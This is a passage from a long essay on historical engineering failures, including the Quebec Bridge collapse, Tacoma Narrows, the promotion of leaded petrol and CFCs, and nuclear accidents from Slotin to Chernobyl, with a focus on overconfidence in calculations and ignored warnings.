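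On 6 August 1907 McLure reported a bend of a different kind, at a joint between two chords. Deans said that Phoenix's workshop must have bent the rib before delivery. Cooper suspected that a beam had struck it during construction. But McLure thought the bend had appeared under load. He could find no mark of a blow, and was sure he would have noticed the bend before the chords went up.

On 27 August McLure measured a chord close to the main pier. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, one rib was 57 millimetres out of line, up from 19 little more than a week before. Arthur Birks, Phoenix's resident engineer, still argued that the bend was old. He knew how carefully the designers had worked, and could calculate that the stress was far below what they expected the chord to bear. The Royal Commission considered his confidence neither unusual nor unreasonable, but he was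 using the design calculations to dismiss evidence that they were wrong.

The foreman, B. A. Yenser, announced that he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight. The bridge company's chief engineer, Edward Hoare, let him go on and wrote to Cooper that a halt would be bad for morale and that they might lose their workforce for the season. Hoare's directors had appointed him although they did not believe he was competent to control the work. Cooper was nearly seventy and so ill that he could seldom leave New York, and he never visited the site while the main steelwork was going up.

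McLure travelled to New York and saw Cooper late in the morning of 29 August. At 12.16 Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He chose that office because he expected it to act fastest, and he wrongly believed that work had already stopped. Deans read the message at about three o'clock and did not pass it on. McLure had promised to wire the site but did not. He reached Phoenix's office at about five, and after a short discussion the engineers decided to wait until morning for a letter from Birks. The bridge fell at almost that minute, in about 15 seconds. Of the 86 men at work, 75 died, including Birks and Yenser.

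That same day, Szlapka had calculated the stress on the lattice rivets. A bowed chord carries its load off centre, and the lattice has to resist the resulting bending. He assumed an average bow of an inch and a half and found that the rivets were already at the highest stress the specification allowed. Yet he, Deans and a colleague had decided that morning that work could safely continue. The commissioners wrote that they could not understand why the engineers had so entirely disregarded this warning.

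The royal commissioners blamed the collapse of the Quebec Bridge on weak latticing and on errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper. They ruled out neglect of duty, a lack of common professional knowledge and a desire to economize. The evidence supports them. They had read the whole correspondence, and the bridge company paid Phoenix by the pound, so Phoenix gained nothing by using less steel. In his first letter after the disaster, which the Government of Canada published among the exhibits, Cooper asked for the truth "regardless of whom it may affect". Deans is harder to judge, because he had successfully opposed the independent check and then, on the last day, assured Hoare that the chords were in the same condition as when they left the workshop.

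The Royal Commission also found that none of the designers had realised how little data they had, and that they had not done the experiments needed to confirm their judgement. It thought engineers could build a safe bridge of 1,800 feet if they used considerably more metal. The replacement, finished in 1917, has the same span and is far heavier. Its centre section fell while being lifted in 1916, killing 13 men, but the completed bridge still stands.

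### Tacoma Narrows and the deflection theory

In a suspension bridge the cables carry the deck, and trusses or girders along the deck stop it from sagging under a heavy vehicle. Engineers at first calculated the necessary stiffness as if the cables kept their shape under traffic. Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, applied a more accurate method to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. This was the deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had published in 1888. It gives the bending in the deck at any point as

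M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

M₀ is the bending that the traffic would cause in a simple beam without cables. H is the horizontal pull in the cables from the bridge's own weight, and h is the extra pull from the traffic. y is the cable's sag at that point, and v is how far the cable and deck sink under the traffic. The older method left out the last term. On a long, heavy bridge, H is very large, so even a small v greatly reduces the bending.

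The equation also favors flexible decks, because a more flexible deck sinks further and the cables relieve it of more bending. In 1933 Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard extended the method to a steady side wind. They showed that the cables would take part of the wind's push, so a deck could be narrower as well as shallower. Moisseiff was a consultant on all three bridges in the table, and each new bridge that stood seemed to confirm the method. The Williamsburg Bridge, which opened in New York in 1903 before the theory came into use there, has trusses 40 feet deep on a span of 1,600 feet, a ratio of 1 to 40.

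| Bridge | Main span | Width | Depth of truss or girder | Width to span | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 ft | 90 ft | 25 ft | 1 to 47 | 1 to 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 ft | 74 ft | 11 ft | 1 to 31 | 1 to 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 ft | 39 ft | 8 ft | 1 to 72 | 1 to 350 |

The Tacoma Narrows deck would have been 60 feet wide and almost 17 feet deep with the Golden Gate Bridge's proportions. Engineers in Washington State had planned trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff proposed the 8-foot girders instead, which were cheaper and, by his calculations, strong enough for the traffic and a steady wind.

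His calculations left out how a deck's movement in the wind changes the forces on it. Wind had already destroyed a suspension bridge in 1854 at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, after violent twisting. The Bronx-Whitestone deck also moved in the wind, and the Tacoma deck rose and fell in waves before the bridge opened in July 1940. Engineers tried to steady it with cables and dampers, and the state paid for model tests at the University of Washington. Few of the engineers seem to have thought the bridge might fall, since the stresses they knew how to calculate were acceptable.

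On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, a fitting on one cable of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge slipped and the deck began to twist, one edge rising as the other fell. About an hour later the main span broke up. The only death was a dog left in a car.

Many physics textbooks blame the Tacoma Narrows collapse on resonance, but the bridge's twisting does not seem to fit that explanation. Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes at a rhythm that matches a structure's natural frequency, as when an adult times each push of a child's swing. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, from the American Institute of Physics, quotes one textbook that blames a fluctuating wind force in step with one of the bridge's natural frequencies. A steady wind has no such rhythm. It does shed eddies from a deck at regular intervals, but the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan estimated in 1991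 that at Tacoma these came about once a second, while the deck took about five seconds to complete a twist. Resonance should also peak at a particular wind speed, and the institute cites a 2003 paper by Bernard Feldman that found no such peak for the twisting.

Billah and Scanlan's explanation is that the twisting fed itself. As the deck tilted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushed the deck further in the direction in which it was already moving. Each swing took energy from the wind. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to one equation for the size of the motion:

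θ = A eᵏᵗ cos(ωt − φ), where k = (a − b)/2

Here A, ω and φ set the starting size, speed and timing of the swing. The damping b measures how readily the bridge loses energy, and a measures how strongly the wind adds energy to the motion. In a light wind a is smaller than b, so k is negative and each swing is smaller than the last. Above some wind speed a exceeds b, and the swings grow exponentially. With an invented value of k = 0.01 per second, the twist would double about every 70 seconds, or 14 swings, until something limited it or broke. Resonance better describes the gentler up-and-down waves of the preceding months, which eddies may well have driven.

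A designer can cure resonance by changing the bridge's natural frequency, but that may not stop a motion that reinforces itself. Stopping it takes a differently shaped deck, more resistance to twisting, or more damping, and Moisseiff's static calculations gave him no reason to provide any of these.

### A thirty-year cycle?

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied failures that came from extending existing designs to new situations. According to American Scientist, he considered four types of large metal bridge, and he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, later pointed out that the failures had occurred about thirty years apart. Discover lists five collapses in the series: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in Melbourne in 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

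According to Sibly and Walker, the first engineers to use a new form are cautious because they know they don't yet understand it well. As more of these bridges stand without trouble, later engineers lengthen the spans, use slimmer parts and trust the calculations more, until some effect that was negligible in small bridges brings down a large one. Thirty years is roughly one professional generation, so the engineers who remember the original doubts may have retired by then.

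Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge (one whose deck hangs from straight cables running to its towers) would fail catastrophically in or around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski, 1995), he argued that engineers pay least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, such as the one between the 1840s and the 1930s.

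The earlier gaps would put the next collapse between 1998 and 2003. Petroski's *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) offered footbridges as the latest case. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed under its first crowds in June 2000 and closed within days, but it did not collapse and was not cable-stayed. After a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in August 2007 and killed 13 people, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". That bridge was a steel truss, a very old form, and had stood for 40 years. A cable-stayed bridge did collapse in Genoa in 2018, but it was about 50 years old and its cables had corroded. The forecast fits these cases only if its bridge type, date and definition of failure can all be changed afterwards.

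The original series has the same weakness. Brady asks in *The 30-year failure cycle* whether it could be coincidence, and five cases picked from a longer list cannot rule that out. If one notable bridge had collapsed exactly every ten years since the 1840s, taking every third collapse would give three separate thirty-year cycles. Other candidates included the Silver Bridge over the Ohio, which fell in 1967 and killed 46 people. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* quotes the official finding that a crack had grown in one link over 40 years. Sibly could reasonably exclude it as a different kind of failure, but only because investigators had already established the cause. The cycle is also little guide to bridge failures in general. In a database discussed in Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail?*, the worst year by far was 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

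The idea that success leads engineers to cut margins has better support than the idea that major bridge failures come about thirty years apart. It doesn't depend on dates, and the Quebec Bridge correspondence shows it happening. But it has the same selection problem, because inquiries follow failures and not the bridges that went well beyond earlier designs and stood. The George Washington Bridge raised the record for a suspension span from 1,850 feet to 3,500 in 1931 and still stands, whereas the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction, would have beaten the cantilever record by only 5%.

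## Leaded petrol and refrigerant gases, 1921 to 2021

The collapse of the Quebec Bridge proved beyond dispute that its designers had been wrong, but leaded petrol did its harm over decades, mostly too little in any one patient for a doctor to notice. Its makers kept calling it safe for more than forty years, and historians still disagree about how far they believed it.

Charles Kettering ran research at General Motors (GM), where the engineer Thomas Midgley worked on fuels for him. An engine gets more work out of petrol if the piston squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark, but in the engines of the time the mixture then burned too abruptly and made a knocking sound. On 9 December 1921 Midgley's team found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock. Kettering later said that petrol needed only about one-thirteenth of 1% of it, according to the U.S. Public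 Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). GM began selling leaded petrol as Ethyl in February 1923. The next year it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the chemical company DuPont made most of the additive.

### Midgley's illness and the deaths at Bayway

Four leading experts wrote to warn GM in 1922, according to the historian Kovarik in *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993). One of them, the chemist Charles Kraus, called tetraethyl lead "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. In December the US Surgeon General asked whether GM had considered public health. Midgley replied that GM had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have too little lead for anyone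 to detect, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

By then Midgley had lead poisoning himself. That winter he and three colleagues had digestive trouble, low body temperature and low blood pressure. He did not hide his illness, and in January 1923 he turned down speaking invitations because a year's work with organic lead had affected his lungs.

The first factory worker died at DuPont in September 1923, and two more died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, the following April. The Dayton deaths reportedly distressed Midgley so much that he considered giving up the programme. Yet within a month or two Kettering was pressing DuPont to double and triple its output. Standard Oil then opened its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey, where workers pushed lead residue through a grating in the floor with pikes, boots and their hands. DuPont engineers who visited in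 September 1924 found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). In late October men at Bayway began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five of them died.

On 30 October Midgley appeared at a press conference in Standard Oil's New York headquarters. He poured the additive over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. He said that breathing the fumes briefly could not have such effects, and that the workers had ignored instructions. When reporters pressed him, he admitted that two men had died at Dayton and that doctors had put more than 50 under observation.

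Like Stover, who stood with his chest against an X-ray tube, Midgley offered his own body as evidence. His claim about brief exposure may well have been true, but the dead men had worked with the additive day after day. He also had reason to know that feeling well was weak evidence of safety. He told the 1925 conference that his staff had at first watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, and that these appeared only after a man was seriously ill.

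### What Midgley seems to have believed

Midgley probably believed that leaded petrol was safe for the public. In February 1923, while recovering in Miami, he wrote to an oil engineer that it was almost incapable of poisoning the public. He thought the exhaust contained too little lead to worry about, and that nobody would repeatedly get leaded petrol on their hands because it stung. He was more worried about laws that competitors and "fanatical health cranks" might promote. He was also open about lead poisoning among his staff, which he would hardly have been if he were hiding a danger. Two months before the Miami letter, he had told a chemist at Cornell that some of the chemist's men might get a slight case of painter's colic, a form of lead poisoning, and that this was nothing to worry about because several of Midgley's own staff had it.

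But his evidence was very thin. It came mainly from an engine-testing garage, where a month's dust had not contained enough lead to poison a person. He was also wrong about the stinging. A navy officer told the 1925 conference that his men did not mind spilling leaded petrol on themselves, and that it was hard to make them wash it off.

His description of the factory workers as heedless is harder to defend, because nobody had properly explained the danger to them. Kettering later recalled that the men at Dayton had thrown the additive at each other, but added that they "did not realize what they were working with". A man in West Virginia who had bottled it for motorists wrote that it had covered his arms to the elbows several times before he learned of any danger.

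GM also restricted research into the hazard. It paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under a contract that gave GM the right to criticize and approve the reports. Officials wrote "Ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their letters, to keep the story out of the newspapers. Midgley wanted outside consultants who could "refute any false propaganda". This looks like concealment, but someone certain that a product is safe may also regard every criticism as propaganda.

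Midgley plainly had a financial motive too. In March 1923 he told Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of the petrol sold in the country, at three cents a gallon. With national sales of about 6 billion gallons a year, that came to $36 million a year. But amoral calculation also requires a known risk, and Irénée du Pont, who ran DuPont, is a better example of it. In August 1924 he read a cautionary report from the companies' own medical committee and wrote that its severity did not disturb him, since nitroglycerin was even more hazardous to make.

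### The alcohol alternative

The best evidence of dishonesty concerns the alternatives to lead. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and told the engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In May 1922, five months after the discovery of the lead additive, he wrote to Kettering that alcohol was unquestionably the fuel of the future. But in April 1925 he contradicted his own published research by telling the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material that could prevent engine knock.

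Lead did have a large practical advantage. A gallon of petrol needed about 3 cubic centimetres of the additive, whereas an alcohol blend had to be 10 to 20% alcohol. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of fuel in 1925, and blending that much would have required 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol. Midgley had estimated in 1921 that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, but the Ford Motor Company reported that it cost 10 to 20 cents to produce. Prohibition also made alcohol hard to obtain, even for experiments. Midgley could honestly have said that lead was the cheapest additive, or the quickest to bring to market.

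Kettering chose his words more carefully at the 1925 conference. He acknowledged that alcohols and benzene-like compounds allowed high compression without knock, but said his team could not get the same result from the bulk of ordinary petrol. He did not explain why refiners couldn't mix those compounds into petrol.

GM also had a reason to prefer lead to alcohol, because it could patent the lead additive, whereas anyone could distil alcohol. It applied for the patent in April 1922. Inventors could patent particular fuel blends too, though, and Kettering and Midgley had patented a half-and-half mixture of benzene and petrol.

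Historians disagree about how to interpret these facts, and Kovarik (1994) describes several of their accounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, admired the discovery as a beautiful piece of planned research. Stuart Leslie, who published a biography of Kettering in 1983, treated alcohol as an illusory goal that the team had briefly pursued. Drawing on Midgley's office files, which became public only in 1991, Kovarik argues that the claim that no alternatives existed was false. He also argues that Kettering at first saw lead as a temporary measure that would make high-compression engines common. These engines could then switch to alcohol when the oil ran out, which geologists at the time expected within a few decades.

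If Kovarik is right about the bridge, the original choice of lead was more reasonable than it looks, but the later denials are harder to excuse. Kovarik finds them "difficult to fathom" and suggests that Kettering's frequent success at things experts called impossible may have led him to disregard the experts on lead as well. In a review of Daniel Stone's book *American Poison*, Wunsch (2026) casts Midgley and Kettering as the villains but wonders whether the profit motive is the greater one. Nobody can yet settle the question, because the laboratory notebooks and the Ethyl Corporation's board minutes are still missing from the public archives.

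### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. He had no legal power to stop the sale of leaded petrol, but the Ethyl Corporation had already suspended it voluntarily.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on exhaust gases, estimated how much lead people would breathe. Exhaust would contain about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide, and the air in busy streets contained about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000. A person who breathed 4,000 litres of that air in ten hours would take in 0.4 litres of carbon monoxide and half a milligram of lead. That was half the daily amount that one toxicologist thought would almost certainly cause poisoning, and many people already had lead in their bodies from other sources. Henderson noted that the figure would be lower if some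 of the lead stuck in the muffler.

Henderson had been less careful during the Bayway crisis, when he warned that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in passers-by. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he had wrongly assumed that the public would be exposed to the additive at full strength.

Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American authority on lead poisoning, said she knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even in a supervised factory. She asked how anyone could control such a hazard across a whole country. She also urged the chemists to look for a substitute, telling them that a varnish used on British fighter planes during the First World War had poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. British chemists had found a replacement for it in 1917, when Britain desperately needed aircraft.

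Frank Howard, replying for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that only proof, not fear, should stop its development. This wrongly put the burden of proof on the additive's critics, since GM and its partners owned the product and could pay for research. Henderson had been willing to study the additive since 1922 if he could do so freely, but the companies had dropped the matter. Because lead accumulates slowly, the proof Howard wanted could come only from years of widespread use, by which time many people would have absorbed the lead.

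Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department thought 27 months of public sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Codman had made the same argument about X-rays in 1901. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, as Needleman and Gee point out, and had privately told the Public Health Service that he shared some of its scientists' concerns.

One physician wanted to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, but few useful chemicals could pass that test. Another delegate objected that if sales stopped, investigators would have nobody to study. In response, Henderson proposed halting general sales for six or eight months and supplying leaded petrol only to the garages under study, which would have produced evidence without exposing the whole country.

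Cumming appointed a committee of medical experts, which examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others over about seven months. It reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, and sales resumed. But the committee warned that wider use and longer exposure might produce illness that its short study could not detect, and said the investigation must continue.

Reid Hunt, a committee member who had himself warned GM in 1922, made one reassuring estimate of public exposure. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Most of that lead had to come out eventually, because an engine could not keep storing it at that rate. Each gallon of petrol contained 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead, or about 3 grams of lead, so an engine that burned 500 gallons a year would have to store roughly another kilogram every year.

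The Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up. For the next forty years, GM and the Ethyl Corporation paid for all the research on the additive.

### Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson

Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati physiologist and the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, led most of that research. Kovarik summarizes Kehoe's position as holding that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. Anyone who objected to leaded petrol therefore had to show that it had made somebody ill. Kehoe set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

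He repeatedly had trouble finding people or animals that had not absorbed lead. At the 1925 conference he reported that guinea pigs treated with leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than untreated ones, because somebody had stored used additive cans in the same room. He admitted that this had spoiled the experiment, but thought it significant that no animal was clearly poisoned. He then compared men who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it was normal. When critics objected, he went to a remote farming village in Mexico and found lead there too, but the villagers' utensils contained lead, so they had also been exposed. His willingness to look again suggests that he believed his theory, but he kept mistaking common lead levels for natural ones.

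Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to work out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair was contaminating the samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

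Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that others could demolish its conclusions. Patterson lost research funding and nearly his job, because some members of the institute's board of visitors worked for oil companies. Layers of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment later confirmed that lead had increased greatly since the industrial revolution.

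Patterson's measurements disproved the claim that modern lead levels were natural, but they could not show how much harm those levels did. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman provided some evidence of that harm in 1979, when he measured lead in children's baby teeth and found that children with more lead tended to have lower IQ scores. Needleman and Gee report damage to the brain and behaviour at 5 micrograms per decilitre or less, a twelfth of Kehoe's threshold for children, and no sign of a safe level.

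In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. They also estimated that more than 170 million of these people had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. Petrol was probably the main source, though paint and pipes contributed, and the figures for older people are rougher because national blood surveys began only in 1976. A doctor could not notice a loss of 2.6 points in one patient, but if everyone in a population with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread lost that much, the number scoring below 70 would rise from about 23 to about 34 in every thousand.

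Leaded petrol disappeared from American roads partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars had from 1975 to clean their exhaust, as Wunsch explains. Its sale for cars ended in the United States by 1996 and worldwide in July 2021, when Algeria stopped selling it.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley's other famous invention is a much clearer case of an honest mistake. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire when they leaked. In 1928 Kettering asked him to find something safer, and Midgley's team chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 he inhaled one of these gases in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it. This was a far better test than washing his hands in tetraethyl lead, because it addressed the known hazards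 of refrigerants, immediate poisoning and fire, and CFCs passed on both.

They are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, which also allows them to drift unchanged into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would attack the ozone that shields life from the same light:

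Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Midgley could not reasonably have foreseen this, since the first theory of how ozone forms in the stratosphere appeared only in 1930. Once warned, the American government banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978 without waiting for proof of damage, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

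## Nuclear experiments, bomb tests and reactors, 1945 to 2011

Unlike leaded petrol, a nuclear accident can cause its worst damage within a second, so people see the mistake at once but have no time to correct it.

### Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. A small ball loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a chain reaction going, but the bricks reflected some of them back. Daghlian was measuring how close he could come to the point where the reaction sustains itself. He dropped a brick onto the pile, which took it past that point, and he died 25 days later.

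On 21 May 1946 his colleague Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same ball. He lowered a metal shell over it by hand, using a screwdriver to stop the shell from closing completely, but the screwdriver slipped. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes him scattering the pieces with his hands almost instantly. The Nuclear Museum's *The Dragon Bites Twice* credits this with sparing the seven other people in the room a dose as high as his own. Slotin died nine days later.

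Slotin had removed the spacers that would have kept the shell open however badly his hand slipped. Working by hand was quick and needed no machinery, which had mattered during the war, and he was unusually good at it. Each successful run seemed to confirm that skill was enough. But spacers only make a difference when somebody slips, so the successful runs could not show whether he needed them.

Slotin had plenty of warning. Daghlian had died only eight months earlier, and by a widely repeated account the physicist Enrico Fermi had told Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept working like this. Slotin also understood radiation injuries far better than the radium dial painters had. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that he was about to return to research in Chicago that included radiobiology. He sincerely but wrongly believed that he could rely on his own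 hands. Daghlian had broken the rules by working alone in the evening, which may have made it easier to blame his death on that than on the method.

Los Alamos tightened its rules properly only after the second death. It then ended hands-on experiments of this kind, and later experimenters worked by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. This kept people at a distance if someone slipped again, rather than relying on them to be more careful.

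Other laboratories and factories continued to rely on workers' skill to prevent accidents. A review of such accidents by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one in December 1978 at the Siberian Chemical Combine, a Soviet plutonium plant. Workers there moved plutonium ingots in containers that could hold enough to start a chain reaction. The written limit at one workstation was one ingot per container, and the plant assumed that proficient, disciplined staff would never exceed its limits by much. One worker, in a hurry, asked another to help him without permission. Neither checked what the other had done, and they put four ingots in the same container, starting a chain reaction. The first worker lost both arms up to the elbows because of the radiation.

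### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best estimate of its power was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. (Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7.) The explosion released 15 megatons, nearly twice the upper estimate of 8.

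About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would feed the explosion. They assumed the rest, lithium-7, was inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons broke it up too, which produced more fuel and much more energy.

A second person has a fair chance of finding an error within a calculation, such as a slip in the arithmetic or a badly measured input, by repeating the work. An error in the assumptions is harder to find, because the second person usually starts from the same assumptions. The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for uncertainties the designers had thought of, and they had left this reaction out.

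The same problem affects any calculated risk. If D is a disaster and A means that the assumptions of the analysis are true, then

P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million if its assumptions hold, but there is one chance in a thousand that they do not, in which case the risk is one in ten. The possibility of wrong assumptions then adds a risk of one in ten thousand, about a hundred times the risk given by the analysis. Making the original analysis more precise would hardly change the total, but testing the assumptions might change it a great deal.

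Fallout from Castle Bravo spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had any say in the calculations behind the test. Los Alamos physicists had been warier of their assumptions during the war, when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

An assumption can also become false long after someone has checked it. At a nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk, designers had made two tanks so narrow that, by their calculations, it would take more than 100 kilograms of uranium to start a chain reaction. The plant later switched to more highly enriched uranium without consulting the regulator, and the tank walls bulged. Because the calculations had shown the tanks to be safe, nobody monitored how much uranium was settling in them. In 1996 staff found a deposit in a neighbouring vessel that had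 been building up for more than ten years, but they didn't look for others. In May 1997 a chain reaction began in the two tanks, and workers later recovered about 24 kilograms of uranium from them. Nobody received a significant dose.

### The Chernobyl reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type whose designers had made an important error about steam. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, published two reports on the accident by its safety advisers. The second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), explains the error in detail and includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg.

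Engineers call steam bubbles in a reactor's cooling water "voids". The void coefficient measures how much the chain reaction speeds up or slows down as bubbles replace water. Slow neutrons split uranium more easily than fast ones, and in most power reactors the cooling water slows them. More steam therefore weakens the reaction, and the void coefficient is negative. The RBMK had a positive void coefficient because blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons, while the water absorbed some of them. When the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, the reaction sped up, and the extra heat boiled more water.

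Physicists measure such effects against β, the small fraction of neutrons that appear late, typically seconds after an atom splits. These late neutrons make a reactor slow enough to control. If a disturbance adds more than β to the reaction, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers calculated that losing the cooling water would add about 2β at first but would then shut the reactor down. Later calculations gave about 5β and no shutdown. The design documents listed the void coefficient as negative, but the designers had not calculated it for power levels below half.

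The emergency shutdown system also had a fault. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down again, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

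How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. With the equivalent of about 30 rods in place, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With 15, the permitted minimum, the shutdown slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds. With seven, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the staff of Unit 4 were carrying out a safety test. They wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), states that the organizers considered this an electrical test that did not affect the reactor's safety. The reactor had run for about three years and was the most successful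 of its type.

The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, reached only 200 megawatts instead of the intended 700, and began the test anyway. The pumps slowed with the turbine, and more of the water turned to steam. At 1.23 a.m. the operators triggered the emergency shutdown, and within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor. Thirty-one people had died by September, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000.

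### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK at Leningrad and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a government commission that met the following May understood that the reactor's design was to blame, and Soviet nuclear scientists called for a faster shutdown system. Nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMK plants the real cause.

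In November and December 1983, specialists starting up two new reactors, Chernobyl Unit 4 and one at Ignalina in Lithuania, measured the effect of the rods' graphite. The scientist responsible for the RBMK called the effect extremely dangerous. He warned that an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction after a drop to half power, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

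The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants of the effect. He said he would change the design and limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but he made no such changes and the limits never came into force. His proposed limit would not have been enough anyway, since it allowed operators to leave the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core. The IAEA attributes the inaction to a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they occurred at Chernobyl in almost every detail.

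Plant managers had therefore heard about the rods, but not about the causes of the Leningrad accident. The operators seem to have understood neither. They knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought this minimum was meant to keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated the number of rods was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

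The Shteynberg commission concluded that the designers had known about the faults but had never worked out the consequences, and did not understand that the faults could lead to disaster. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced the main technical remedies, which suggests that the designers had known for some time what needed fixing. They could still have sincerely believed the reactor was safe, because someone can know how to improve a machine without expecting it to explode. Withholding the causes of the Leningrad accident, however, was concealment, and it left the operators unable to judge the risk.

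### The reports of 1986 and 1992, and "safety culture"

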